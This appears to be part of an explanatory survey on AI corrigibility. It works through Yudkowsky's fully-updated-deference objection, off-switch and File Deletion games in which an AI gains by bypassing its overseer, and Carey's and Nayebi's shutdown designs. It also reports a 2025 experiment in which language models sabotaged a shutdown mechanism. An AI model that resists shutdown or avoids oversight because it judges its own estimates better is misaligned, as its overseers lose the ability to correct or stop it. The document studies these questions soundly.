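An AI may have a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned much, because it can expect to learn more later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to relying on uncertainty about values, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. It has five premises:

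1. The AI is unsure which of several utility functions is correct, and no single outcome does well under all of them.
2. People tend to pursue the correct one, so their behaviour is evidence about which it is.
3. If the AI stays on, it can gather more of this evidence and then pursue the function it settles on more effectively than people could.
4. The AI can foresee this before it has gathered the evidence.
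5. The function it settles on will be far from what people really want.

The first four premises give the AI a reason to avoid shutdown now, and the fifth makes that dangerous.

For example, suppose the AI was pursuing one utility function when people reached for the off switch. It concludes that this function was wrong and that two others are equally likely to be right. Pursuing the correct one would be worth 100 and the other nothing. People know which is correct but are less capable, so they would achieve 60 by themselves.

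| The AI's option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Guess which function is correct and pursue it | 50 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the rest to people | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which function is correct, then pursue it | Up to 100 |

Shutting down is better than guessing, and this is the usual argument that an uncertain AI will defer. But if the AI expects to identify the correct function more than 60% of the time, staying on is better than shutting down.

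Designers could try to rule out the third option by making the AI believe that it can't learn which function is correct from what people do. But then the AI would also have no reason to think that people would pursue the correct function after shutting it down, since the second premise supports both deferring and staying on to learn.

In the original off-switch game, the overseer's decision is the AI's only source of information, which rules out the third option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information the AI can get and on how well its confidence matches its evidence.

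Repetition can have the same effect in everyday cases. Suppose Alice rejects a hotel and switches Rob off with nine trips left. A guesthouse Rob hasn't proposed yet is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 to her per trip. If Rob ignored the command and asked her about the guesthouse, the expected gain over the nine trips would be 0.5 × 5 × 9 = 22.5, compared with 0 if he shut down.

Part of the problem is that Alice has too few answers to choose from. If she could also say "not this one, but stay on", choosing shutdown would suggest that she doesn't want the guesthouse either. Her noise level also matters, because people usually find long plans harder to judge than single steps. An AI that plans further ahead may therefore face a noisier overseer just as its own uncertainty falls.

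### Is a confident AI right not to defer?

One reply is that the first four premises are harmless by themselves, because an AI that resists shutdown only when shutdown really would be worse for people by their own values is serving them well. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find Yudkowsky's objection very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is more to learn.

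The dispute is therefore mainly about the fifth premise. Russell and Yudkowsky debated it in a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its initial beliefs ruled out all the better ones. If the function were only slightly wrong and people still got 99.9% of the possible utility, he argued, they would probably do far better than through their own efforts.

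Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently state. The AI would also resist attempts to correct the rule, for the same reason it resists shutdown.

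Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Errors in the noise model are a reason to think it could, and they weaken Russell's first argument, because an AI can become almost certain of something false even if it initially considered the truth reasonably likely.

Alice chooses between hotels A and B. She prefers A but often overlooks it, so 68 of her 100 bookings are for B. Rob starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either hotel. He assumes that she always considers both and that the gap between them is 0.74β. Each booking of B then multiplies the odds that she prefers B by 2.1, and each booking of A divides them by 2.1. After 100 bookings, the odds that she prefers B are about 400 billion to one.

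If Alice now objects to B and asks for A, Rob treats this as one more noisy choice, and the odds fall only to about 190 billion to one. Alice could easily correct Rob after two or three bookings, but after 100 she would have to object 37 times in a row.

This doesn't prove the fifth premise, because a wrong noise model can also do little harm. Russell's second argument is sound if people get 99.9% of the achievable utility, but a small error in the noise model doesn't guarantee that they will, as the results on discount factors showed.

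How much a designer should worry depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong. Suppose the AI that started with μ = 1 and σ = 2 now acts whenever its final estimate of U is positive. This is worth 1.40 if the estimate is exact, but only 0.69 if the estimate is unrelated to U and still positive 69% of the time. Always asking the overseer at τ = 1 is worth 1.32 in both cases. A designer who thought there was more than an 11% chance that the estimate was unrelated to U would therefore want the AI to keep asking.

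The AI's calculation leaves out this 11% because the AI assumes its model of human noise is correct. Making the AI unsure of that model would help only if the uncertainty gave it a reason to heed an override. But behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, so some of the uncertainty would be permanent, and Arbital argues that the AI would average over it.

### What the overseer may still know

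Learning someone's values doesn't reveal everything that determines U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI could know a person's utility function exactly and still choose an action that she knows would be disastrous, because it lacks a fact that she has.

Suppose Rob knows exactly what Alice likes in a hotel but not whether her meeting is still on. The booking is worth 10 if the meeting is on and −30 if it has been cancelled, which Rob thinks is 10% likely. Then G = 9 and L = 3. If Alice knows whether the meeting is on but answers wrongly at rate e, Δ = 3 − 12e, so Rob should defer unless she is wrong more than 25% of the time.

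This reason to defer can also disappear, because Rob could ask whether the meeting is still on and then make the decision itself. The reason lasts only while Alice has relevant knowledge that she hasn't shared or can't easily explain.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The AI may also have private information. Garber et al. show that it may then avoid the off switch even if the human never errs and both want the same outcome. They study *optimal play*, the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff for the two together.

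In the File Deletion Game, an AI has code that will delete some files for a user. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Only she knows the version, and only the AI knows the type of code. The table shows the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is 0.

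| The user's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, because the average payoff is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and approves on version 2.0, because the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The expected payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and consults the human only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do without further communication. The AI bypasses her half the time, including one case in which she would have been right to stop it.

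Garber et al. prove that the AI can always defer in optimal play if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, as in the original off-switch game. If the human knows nothing useful that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

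| The user's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks. She approves only on 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which she refuses only on 1.0. The expected payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always asked. She is better off seeing the whole number under either policy, but the AI now has a reason to ask her half as often.

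Making the AI less informed can also make it defer less. If the user infers nothing from the fact that the AI asked, giving her more information can lower the payoff, which could give the AI a reason to keep her uninformed.

### Limited and full communication

If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, she knows everything it knows, so it can always defer. In the File Deletion Game, she would then approve exactly the code that works, which gives an expected payoff of 2.

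A limited communication channel can have the opposite effect. Garber et al. describe a game in which the AI makes one of three observations, two rare and one common. If it can't send messages, its best policy is always to defer, for an expected payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, it can defer in the rare cases, tell the human which one has occurred, and act without asking in the common case. This raises the expected payoff to 9.75. The rare cases can be as rare as we like, so the AI might almost never defer.

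With the published payoffs, though, the AI can also get 9.75 by always deferring and using the same message for the common case and one of the rare ones, so the example shows only that it *may* defer less. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie. Acting without asking in the common case is then worth 9.875, compared with 9.75 for always deferring. With this change, always deferring is still best when the AI can't send messages.

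Human error can undo the benefit of full communication. Suppose the AI tells the user which type of code it has, but she gives the wrong answer with probability e. In the first File Deletion Game, asking about everything is worth 2 − 3.5e, while asking only about modern code is worth 1.75 − 2.5e. If she is wrong more than 25% of the time, the AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking.

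In all these games, the AI avoids oversight only when this raises the human's expected payoff. Garber et al. still think avoiding oversight could be a concern, because a payoff function may leave out part of what a person wants. They don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game to look for utility functions that would guarantee an AI accepts correction.

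## Further observations and rules that rely less on the noise model

Most of the mistakes described so far arise because an AI can't tell which of a person's choices are errors from the choices alone. A designer could let the AI observe something besides choices, just as varied menus and recorded defaults help it detect inattention. Or the designer could give it a rule for deferring that still protects people when its noise model is wrong.

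### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide faster when the options differ more in value. In *Time will tell*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show that this regularity can replace an assumption about the shape of the noise. In their model, a person who compares x with y perceives a utility difference v, which varies around the true difference from one occasion to the next. She chooses x if v is positive and y if it is negative. She chooses faster the further v is from zero, but the analyst doesn't have to know how much faster.

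Let p be the probability that she chooses x, and F(x)(t) the share of her choices of x that take no longer than t. Her choices reveal that she prefers x if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F(x)(t) for every t.

In other words, for any time limit, she chooses x within the limit at least as often as y. With no limit, this means she chooses x at least half the time.

The proof uses the fact that she chooses x within t exactly when the difference v is above some level k, and y within t exactly when v is below −k. If the condition holds, v is above k at least as often as it is below −k, for every such k, so the average of v can't be negative. The model assumes that the noise averages to zero, so this average is the true difference.

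Response times can help with a case that choice frequencies could not settle. Alice approves an action 40% of the time, and its possible values to her are either +10 and −1 or +1 and −10. Suppose she takes about two seconds to answer when 10 is at stake and about eight seconds when 1 is at stake. The table shows 100 decisions.

| What the action is worth | Approvals within 5 seconds | Refusals within 5 seconds | All approvals | All refusals | What the condition reveals |
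|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −1, average +3.4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 | Nothing |
| +1 or −10, average −5.6 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 | The action is bad for her on average |

In the first row, Rob learns not to trust the majority of her answers. It can't learn that the action is good on average, because the condition never favours an option she chooses less than half the time.

This caution loses little if a standard noise model is correct. The condition recovers every preference under any symmetric noise, including logistic and Gaussian noise, and also in drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough.

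An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can also compare options that the person has never chosen between. Suppose Alice picks the hotel over the guesthouse 80% of the time and over the hostel 60% of the time. If both comparisons are equally noisy, her preference for the hotel is stronger over the guesthouse than over the hostel, so she prefers the hostel to the guesthouse. But perhaps she picks the hostel as often as she does only because she finds hostels hard to judge, in which case she might prefer the guesthouse.

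Let m be the hotel's true lead in one comparison. By symmetry, v is above 2m as often as it is below zero, so each has probability 1 − p. The occasions when v is above 2m are the fastest (1 − p)/p of her choices of the hotel. The response time at that percentile is therefore the time she takes when the hotel seems better by exactly 2m, and a shorter time means a larger lead. Here Rob should compare the 25th percentile for the guesthouse with the 67th for the hostel. If these are six seconds and four seconds, the hotel leads the hostel by more than it leads the guesthouse, so she prefers the guesthouse to the hostel after all.

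Some evidence suggests that this works with real people. The published version of *Time will tell* (2021) reports "remarkable prediction accuracy" when its tools are applied. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* used choices between money now and money later to estimate how much people discount the future. Estimates from response times alone were nearly identical to estimates from the choices. An abstract from the American Economic Association reports that eBay sellers are quick to accept good offers and reject bad ones, and take hours longer to reject good offers or accept bad ones.

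Speed has other causes too. Interruptions do no harm if they are unrelated to the decision, but if the refuse button is nearer to Alice's thumb, she will refuse faster whatever she thinks of the hotel. The method also cannot detect a bias that shifts all her judgements in one direction, because it assumes that errors average to zero. The condition gives only the sign of the average utility, so to calculate Δ, Rob still has to know how often she errs and at what stakes.

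### Tasks with known goals and uncertain results

If the AI already knows what someone is trying to do, it can see their mistakes directly. Suppose Alice's employer tells her to book the cheapest room that meets a list of requirements. Any other booking is an error, and the AI could use the pattern of errors to interpret the bookings she makes for herself.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid, and trained a neural network to imitate their planning on tasks with known rewards. They then used the network to infer rewards on other tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss of accuracy was much larger than the benefit of learning the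 bias. They concluded that AI systems need to combine learning from data with assumptions about known human biases.

The approach also assumes that people err in the same way on both sets of tasks, but Alice may follow her employer's list carefully and book her own holidays on impulse. Some assumption of this kind is needed because behaviour alone can't separate values from errors. This one is easier to judge than an assumption about the exact shape of her noise.

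Choices under uncertainty are another source of information about values. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who must choose between two actions before they know which one will turn out right. In an earlier example, a hotel was worth 10 to Alice if her meeting went ahead and −30 if it didn't. She should book it only if the chance of a meeting is above 75%, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected harm. If Rob sees her book at 80% and decline at 70%, it can infer that a wasted booking is about three times as bad as a useful one is good. If she always knew whether the meeting was on, Rob could not learn this ratio from her choices.

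Laidlaw and Russell prove that uncertainty makes such trade-offs easier to learn, and that an observer can recover them exactly even from the choices of some people who decide suboptimally. But the observer has to know the probabilities involved. If Alice thinks a meeting is 90% likely but Rob thinks it is 75% likely, Rob will misread her caution.

### Choosing in order to teach

A person who knows that an AI is watching can choose actions that make their goal clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can matter even when the person makes no mistakes.

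In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person may want both new blocks at the side (goal A), or one at the side and one on top (goal B). With goal A, the only good move is to place a block at the side. With goal B, placing a block at the side or on top is a good move.

The robot starts with a probability b that the goal is A, and then sees the person place a block at the side. Someone with goal A always does this. The robot assumes that someone with goal B picks either good move half the time, so it raises the probability of A to

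b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is a ceiling that assuming a more rational person can't raise, because the calculation already assumes perfect choices. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this, because placing a block on top would also be wrong. Such a ceiling appears whenever one goal's best actions are a subset of another's.

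A person who anticipates the robot's reaction has a reason to choose differently. When the goal is B, placing a block on top rules out A, so the robot will almost certainly respond correctly. Placing it at the side leaves the robot less sure. If the robot responds with logistic noise at β = 1, the top is worth 1.76 to someone with goal B, and the side 1.32. For someone with goal A, the side is still better. The two goals now lead to different moves, so a robot that expects this can identify the goal from one block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such a pair of strategies for the person and the robot is optimal if every goal has its own signal and signalling never requires a worse move.

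The robot must still be right about whether the person is teaching. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape when goal A has a probability of 20%.

| | The person picks any good move at random | The person chooses in order to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she isn't teaching | 80% | 80% |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 60% | 100% |

In this example, the robot should assume that people are teaching if at least half of them are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that assumes this is more responsive and gives people more control. That is true for people who know the convention, but others lose some control because the robot treats their arbitrary moves as messages. The guarantee also applies in the limit of perfect rationality. A person who makes small errors may not signal reliably if the robot responds with very little noise and starts out confident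 of B, because the two moves are then almost equally good for someone with goal B.

### Obeying first and checking the model

None of these observations removes every doubt about the noise model, so a designer may want the AI to hold back from acting on its own conclusions. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey every order at first, then use those orders to check its model before it overrules anyone.

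The check relies on their Theorem 4, which concerns the first order a robot hears. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys it if any weights on the robot's list of features would make the ordered action the best one. Under logistic noise, scaling up such weights brings the probability of the order close to 1. If some other action were best, the order would have a probability of at most one half. The most likely weights are therefore ones that justify the order. (The theorem puts a large cap on the weights, because otherwise the robot could always improve the fit by scaling them up further.)

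If this robot refuses a first order, every other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights must refuse it too. A Bayesian robot may refuse a first order that another such robot would obey, because its prior can outweigh a single order.

After the trial, the robot goes back over the orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its estimates. Otherwise, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it goes on obeying. If Rob records only price, as in the earlier example, and Alice orders the quietest of ten hotels on each trip, about eight in ten of her orders will fail the check, because only the cheapest and the most expensive hotels can pass.

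In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this rule improved the results of robots that lacked relevant features. Robots with the right features did as well as before once the trial was over. But in the earlier example, where Alice names the wrong kind of hotel 20% of the time, obeying her for a trial of ten trips leads to about 1.2 more wrong bookings than following the majority of her orders so far.

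The check can't detect a wrong noise level, though that error doesn't change what a maximum-likelihood robot does. It is also useless when there are only two options and they differ on some feature, because some weights will always justify either one. An AI that receives only the orders "approve" and "switch off" would therefore always pass. Carey describes another failure, in which a programming error makes the AI treat a good action and a bad one as the same. The AI predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check, but then always takes the bad action, so it will never shut down if shutting down was the good one.

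### Deferring if any plausible noise model favours it

A designer could instead have the AI keep every noise model that fits the data and defer if Δ is positive under at least one of them. This rule favours deferring, whereas an AI that maximises expected utility would average over the models.

Suppose Rob is 90% confident in a hotel, with G = 40.5 and L = 0.5. Rob has tested Alice on proposals that both of them later agreed were good or bad. It considers every pair of error rates within standard 95% intervals around the results.

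| Test results | Δ at the observed error rates | Highest plausible Δ | Lowest plausible Δ | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused 2 of 100 good proposals, approved 10 of 100 bad ones | −0.36 | 0.38 | −2.4 | Asks |
| Refused 20 of 1,000 good proposals, approved 100 of 1,000 bad ones | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.8 | Books without asking |

With the smaller test, Rob asks even though the best estimate is that asking loses 0.36 per booking, but with the larger test he no longer gives the overseer the benefit of the doubt. The rule therefore protects an overseer from hasty conclusions about her reliability, but not from a large body of evidence that she errs.

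Further observations cannot resolve some doubts. When Alice approved an action 40% of the time, Δ was positive if her refusals reflected changing needs and −2.04 if they were errors. Her choice frequencies fit both accounts, so under this rule Rob would keep asking her forever, even if asking loses 2.04 every time.

The designer also has to decide which models count as plausible. A model in which the person never errs can fit any behaviour if her values are strange enough. If Rob could never exclude that model, the rule would require asking whenever there was any doubt about U. The rule also can't help an AI that is certain its plan is good, because its Δ is not positive under any noise model.

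### When the AI's values contain a bug

Carey's games show how dangerous that kind of certainty can be. An AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and can give the AI orders. In 10% of AIs, a programming error has reversed a sign in the reward function, so these AIs believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

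A faulty AI always takes the risky action because it expects the action to be worth at least 2. In 5% of all cases the AI is faulty and the action is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, so no policy the person follows can make it positive.

An off button that the AI may ignore does not help, because the faulty AI calculates that going on is worth more than shutting down. More evidence about the person's wishes does not correct this, since the error is in how the AI calculates value.

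A built-in override does help. Suppose the AI must shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe action every time. A working AI takes it, for a result of 1. A faulty one starts the risky action, and she shuts it down before it does any harm, for a result of 0. The average result is 0.9.

The override also tolerates a good deal of human error. If she fails to stop a faulty AI with probability f, the average is 0.9 − 2.4f, which is positive as long as she stops more than about 62% of faulty AIs.

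The benefit vanishes if the AI can reach the risky outcome by a route where the button doesn't work. A faulty AI takes that route because the person might press the button, and the average is negative again. Carey considers paying the AI to accept shutdown:

- With a large reward for shutting down, working AIs shut down as well, and the average is zero.
- With compensation equal to whatever the AI expected from carrying on, the AI has no reason to pay even a small price to avoid the button. But it will still avoid the button if doing so brings a small gain, for instance because it can use the button's hardware for something else.

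Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that the AI should have a slight incentive to keep the module. This is a much weaker requirement than an error-free model of human values and noise. How to create that incentive remains an open problem.

### Ranking shutdown above every other goal

Another proposal is to make accepting shutdown a goal that outranks all the AI's tasks. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist shutdown.

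They explain why a simple bonus for obeying isn't enough. Suppose obeying a shutdown command is worth 100, and each unfinished task is worth 10. An AI with eleven tasks left would gain by disobeying. The designer could raise the bonus, but a long enough list of tasks would still outweigh it. An infinite bonus would also fail, because adding 10 or 20 to infinity gives the same total, so the AI couldn't tell a good task from a better one.

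Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a *lexicographic* utility. The AI first compares two plans by whether they comply with the person's instruction to shut down or stay on, and compares their value for the task only if they tie. They recommend building this ranking in rather than having the AI learn it from choices. If the data didn't record which instruction the person had given, for example, the AI would learn a general preference for being on or off, and would try to bring that state about.

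Benavoli and colleagues assume that human noise affects only judgements about tasks, because a shutdown instruction is simple enough for anyone to understand. But people who understand it can still press the button by accident, or because they have misjudged what the AI is doing, and the AI will obey those mistakes too. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement a strict ranking of priorities. They also warn that such rankings work badly under uncertainty. For example, an AI that ranked "do not kill" first might refuse to drive, because every trip has some chance of a fatal accident.

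If the designer extends this priority to asking for approval, the loss from human error can be small compared with the benefit of the protection. When Rob is 90% confident and Alice errs 2% of the time, always asking her loses about 0.32 per booking by Rob's calculation. If Rob is wrong and the hotel would leave her 50 worse off, asking saves her 49 on average. Always asking is worthwhile if Rob is wrong in this way at least once in about 150 bookings.

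Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a fuller ranking of the AI's goals: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Nayebi combines them in a weighted sum, which avoids the problem with a finite bonus because the value of the task has an upper limit. Waiting has so much weight that the lower goals together can't make up for skipping it. In a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy is therefore always to ask, whatever the human's error rate and whatever each side knows.

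This guarantees deference without a noise model, but it doesn't guarantee that deference does any good. Nayebi proves that an AI can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on average. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi also assumes that the human always switches the AI off when she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. Human noise violates the first assumption. The error rates still matter because, by the two-rate formula, deferring to a fallible overseer is better than shutting down only if (1 − e1)G is greater than e2·L.

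Nayebi extends the result to many steps and to copies that the AI makes of itself, but only under very demanding conditions. One is that the safety margin for irreversible effects, which can't exceed the weight on avoiding them, must be larger than a bound on future rewards. Given the required order of the weights, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 0.1, so that each step matters less than a tenth as much as the one before. The proof therefore doesn't cover AIs that plan ahead in any normal sense.

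### Learning when to ask

An AI that always asks takes a lot of human attention. In *The Oversight Game*, the AI learns from experience which decisions are worth asking about. At each step it chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, while the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the AI's action or shut it down only if the AI asks and she oversees at the same step. The system that proposes actions stays fixed, and the two players learn only when to use these controls.

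In the main version, both players receive the same reward. Any unsafe action reduces it by a large amount, and it falls by a small amount each time the AI asks or the human oversees. If asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 0.1 and an unsafe action reduces it by 50, a check that always works is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%. If the human misses half the dangers, the threshold doubles to 0.8%. The players don't have to calculate this threshold from a noise model, because the human's errors affect the rewards they both receive.

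The paper proves that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the human can't lose. With a shared reward, this is true by definition. It also holds with different rewards if the AI's and the human's incentives fit together in a particular way and the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The paper also proves that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight further without giving up safety.

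In one test, the AI had learned efficient routes across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so she replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and the share of steps with oversight fell from about 50% to 28%. The researchers also used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to handle unclear requests, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two language models, one playing the human, learned to coordinate their checks on the risky steps. Since a model played the human, this test provides no direct evidence about human error.

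This approach replaces the noise model with other requirements. Someone has to specify which actions are unsafe, and an action missing from that list carries no penalty. The players also learn from violations, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when a single violation could be disastrous. What they learn depends on the overseer in training, so an AI that trained with an alert person may ask too little, or about the wrong things, when a tired one takes over. The human can't correct that mistake, because she can't intervene when the AI plays.
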